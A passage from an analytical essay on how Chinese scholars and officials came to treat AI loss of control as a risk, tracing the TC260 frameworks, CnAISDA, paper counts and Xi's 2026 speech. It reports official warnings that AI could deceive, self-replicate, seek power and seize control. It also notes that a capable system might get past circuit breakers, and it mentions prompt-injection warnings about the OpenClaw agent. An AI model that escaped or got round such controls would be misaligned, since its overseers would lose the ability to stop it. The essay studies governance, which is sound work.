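Philosophers continued their own line of argument. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a report on superintelligence in July 2026 that cites Zhao Tingyang and treats the danger as a change in how people exist, which ordinary risk management can't address. They propose an ethical contract between people and machines, under which the system would suspend any matter on which the two sides conflict and leave people to settle it by discussion. Like Zhao's self-destruct device, the contract would work only if the machine complied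 with it when needed.

### How many papers

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, averaged over the six months before May 2024. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of these roughly 90 papers, which included work on making models forget dangerous knowledge and on testing them for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness".

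No count of Chinese papers from before 2023 uses Concordia AI's narrower definition of safety, so nobody can say how many times larger the field became. ETO estimated that roughly 3,750 safety articles with Chinese authors appeared between 2017 and 2022, or about 52 a month, but it defined safety much more broadly. Comparing that estimate with Concordia AI's later count would make the field appear to have collapsed.

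Chinese research on AI safety very probably grew. Singer and colleagues also describe a noticeable increase, citing a broad survey of alignment methods and SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic misuse and manipulation. Concordia AI has an interest in showing that its field is thriving, but that could hardly account for 90 papers. Part of the growth came from the spread of large language models, since researchers could hardly have written about their safety before there were many to study.

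Chinese researchers can now measure some of what Liu and colleagues could only describe, and the most recent evidence comes from test results instead of paper counts. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, its risk monitoring in May 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

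### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

Official texts of 2017 to 2022 called for controllable AI but gave little detail about what might escape control. TC260, the national committee for information security standards, gave some detail in its 2024 security requirements for generative AI. The requirements, which Wasil and Durgin quote, told service providers to be cautious about any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The document was much more exact about speech. It required providers to suspend a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, but set no comparable threshold for a model that copied itself.

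In September 2024, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. In an entry headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", the committee wrote that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The earlier official Chinese documents covered in the preceding sections were less explicit.

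TC260's remedies didn't match its warning, which it had listed last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Its only technical measures for that whole group were to screen data and outputs for discrimination and to equip systems in key sectors with emergency controls. An emergency control in a hospital is useful, but it couldn't stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere. TC260 also used "loss of control" in another entry for an ordinary failure caused by misuse or an outside attack, so the phrase can be as ambiguous as "controllable" was.

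TC260 revised the framework in September 2025 and gave loss of control more prominence. Jiang (2025), in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the framework's warning that nobody can rule out sudden leaps in intelligence that create "risks of vying with humanity for control". The revision also added a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix that put human control first. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to another new measure, "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This is a more practical version of the right to halt an AI system in the 2021 ethical norms, because it specifies a mechanism for developers to build. As with the earlier right, a capable system might find a way around it.

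Sheehan and Singer think the revision was aimed mainly at a domestic audience, although the drafters issued an official English translation and said they had written the first version partly to promote agreement among governments. The regulator released the revision at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, and TC260 had already turned parts of the first version into technical standards. Sheehan and Singer also note that control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules up to then, and they didn't expect that to change.

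The wording reached the top of the government in July 2026, when Xi said in a speech that AI must stay "always under human control" and mentioned the risk of "loss of control" (失控). The demand for human control was already in the 2021 norms. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst at MERICS, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, though he had raised it in January when discussing future technologies in general. She doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by it as alignment researchers do. The day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. That would cover people relying too much on chatbots as well as machines resisting correction.

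Two months later the committee released TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its preface states that AI already tends to accelerate itself through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. This is the concern behind the intelligence explosion in the 2021 paper, though the preface does not mention consciousness. The drafters also said they sought to answer four "questions of the times" about AI, evidently those in Xi's speech, the first of which was how to get along with thinking machines. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), they worked under the guidance of the national internet regulator.

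Even so, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same framework. None of the three versions is a law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. It also describes official guidelines for AI emergencies that refer only briefly to the risks of the most advanced systems. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance.

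Most day-to-day official warnings still concerned familiar kinds of *anquan*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that when the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plug-ins and leaked data. The Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. The title drew over a million views on one social network.

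### A safety institute without a laboratory

In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. The founding date MIRI gives, June 2025, is when Singer and colleagues published their study of the association.

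The association links existing organisations, including BAAI, Tsinghua and a research academy under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 people. The association's website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

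CnAISDA's launch document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Zeng's 2019 clause mentioned neither thresholds nor existential risk. The people behind the association also had much better access to government than the early writers did. Fu Ying, who announced the association, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. In July 2025, CnAISDA held the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

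China's current main channel may soon lose that role. In the newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected a new world AI organisation to take over. That organisation now exists in Shanghai, and Xi presented it in his speech mainly as a way to help developing countries share in AI.

### The same few early texts

Later reports tend to cite the same few documents, and events after 2023 affect how those documents are interpreted. Wasil and Durgin print seven Chinese quotations on safety. They credit the first, the sentence about an intelligence explosion being catastrophic by default, to scientists at Peking University without naming the authors or giving a date. It matches the June 2021 paper. It is the only one of the seven about an intelligence explosion, so when they write that top Chinese scientists discuss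 the idea, they are relying on one sentence that was three years old and came largely from Bostrom.

The stated method was to look for statements that acknowledge extreme risks. Such a search can show that the concern existed but not how common it was, because it leaves out sceptics like Tan Tieniu.

Singer and colleagues are more careful about dates but sometimes read early phrases generously. They say that concern about catastrophic risk first featured significantly in policy with the 2021 ethical norms, because these required that AI always remain under human control. But the committee seems to have written the norms with existing products in mind. Singer and colleagues also mention that Fu led work in 2019 on principles under which AI should be safe and controllable. "Controllable" was one of the most overused words in Chinese technology policy, though readers who know that Fu later announced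 a safety institute will naturally take it to mean human control of dangerous machines.

MIRI says China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Its source for 2017 is the State Council's AI plan, and all the statements it quotes are from 2023 or later. The plan called for international cooperation, but it is poor evidence of concern about superintelligence.

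One test that guards against hindsight is whether a reader would have taken a text as a warning about AGI on the day it appeared. The 2021 paper, the survey and Zhao's essay pass because they discuss the danger openly, but the 2021 norms and the 2017 plan don't. The Beijing clause passes narrowly, because it names superintelligence without describing what it might do.

Quoting the same sources repeatedly can also make the early record look thinner than it was. Fang's 2020 warning is quoted much less often than the 2021 paper, though it came from someone with a long career in state information security. Other warnings like it may well exist.

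### Three ways to read the early record

The harshest reading is that China neglected these risks. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the Eurasia Group consultancy, writes in DigiChina's forum that while Chinese models lagged behind, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority and thought rules on applications were enough. The record supports this reading well for officials, who left AGI out of nearly everything they published even though they had the arguments available, in some cases from members of their own expert committee.

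The charge of neglect is less fair to scholars than to officials, and official neglect wasn't unique to China. Every American statement that Wasil and Durgin quote dates from 2023 or 2024. They looked mainly for statements by policymakers and testimony to Congress, so these dates are little evidence about American researchers, but they suggest that American politicians also came to the subject late.

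The best evidence that few people in China worked on the problem comes from Chinese authors such as Liu Yidong and Huang. Chinese specialists couldn't find a research programme either, so its apparent absence can't be explained by foreigners overlooking it. Foreign readers certainly missed some of the arguments, most of which appeared only in Chinese. There is also some support for the view that Chinese concern was continuous, in Gao's two lists of remedies and in the survival of "always under human control" from the 2021 norms to Xi's speech.

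Singer and colleagues offer a third account, which I find the most convincing. A small group of scientists had worried about these risks since the late 2010s, and its members and their allies gained influence after 2023 as models improved and foreign governments took up the subject. The timing fits this account. In November 2023 China signed the declaration of the British AI summit at Bletchley Park, which acknowledged the potential for "catastrophic" harm. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes there, and Chinese groups were soon competing to become China's equivalent.

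Several possible causes arrived almost together, which makes them hard to separate, but they seem to have had different effects. TC260 attributed its 2025 revision to reasoning models and freely available models that had advanced "beyond expectation", so better technology probably drove the frameworks. CnAISDA looks more like a response to foreign institutions, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. Lu also points to national status, since a country whose models are close to the best has more reason to show that it takes their dangers seriously.

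Zeng and Xue had been involved since 2019, but Yao and Fu, who became two of the most prominent figures, have much less of a known record on superintelligence from before 2023. Their standing with the government helped the cause more than another decade of essays would have. Their success has still been limited, since the state-affiliated think tank that AI Safety in China described gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.
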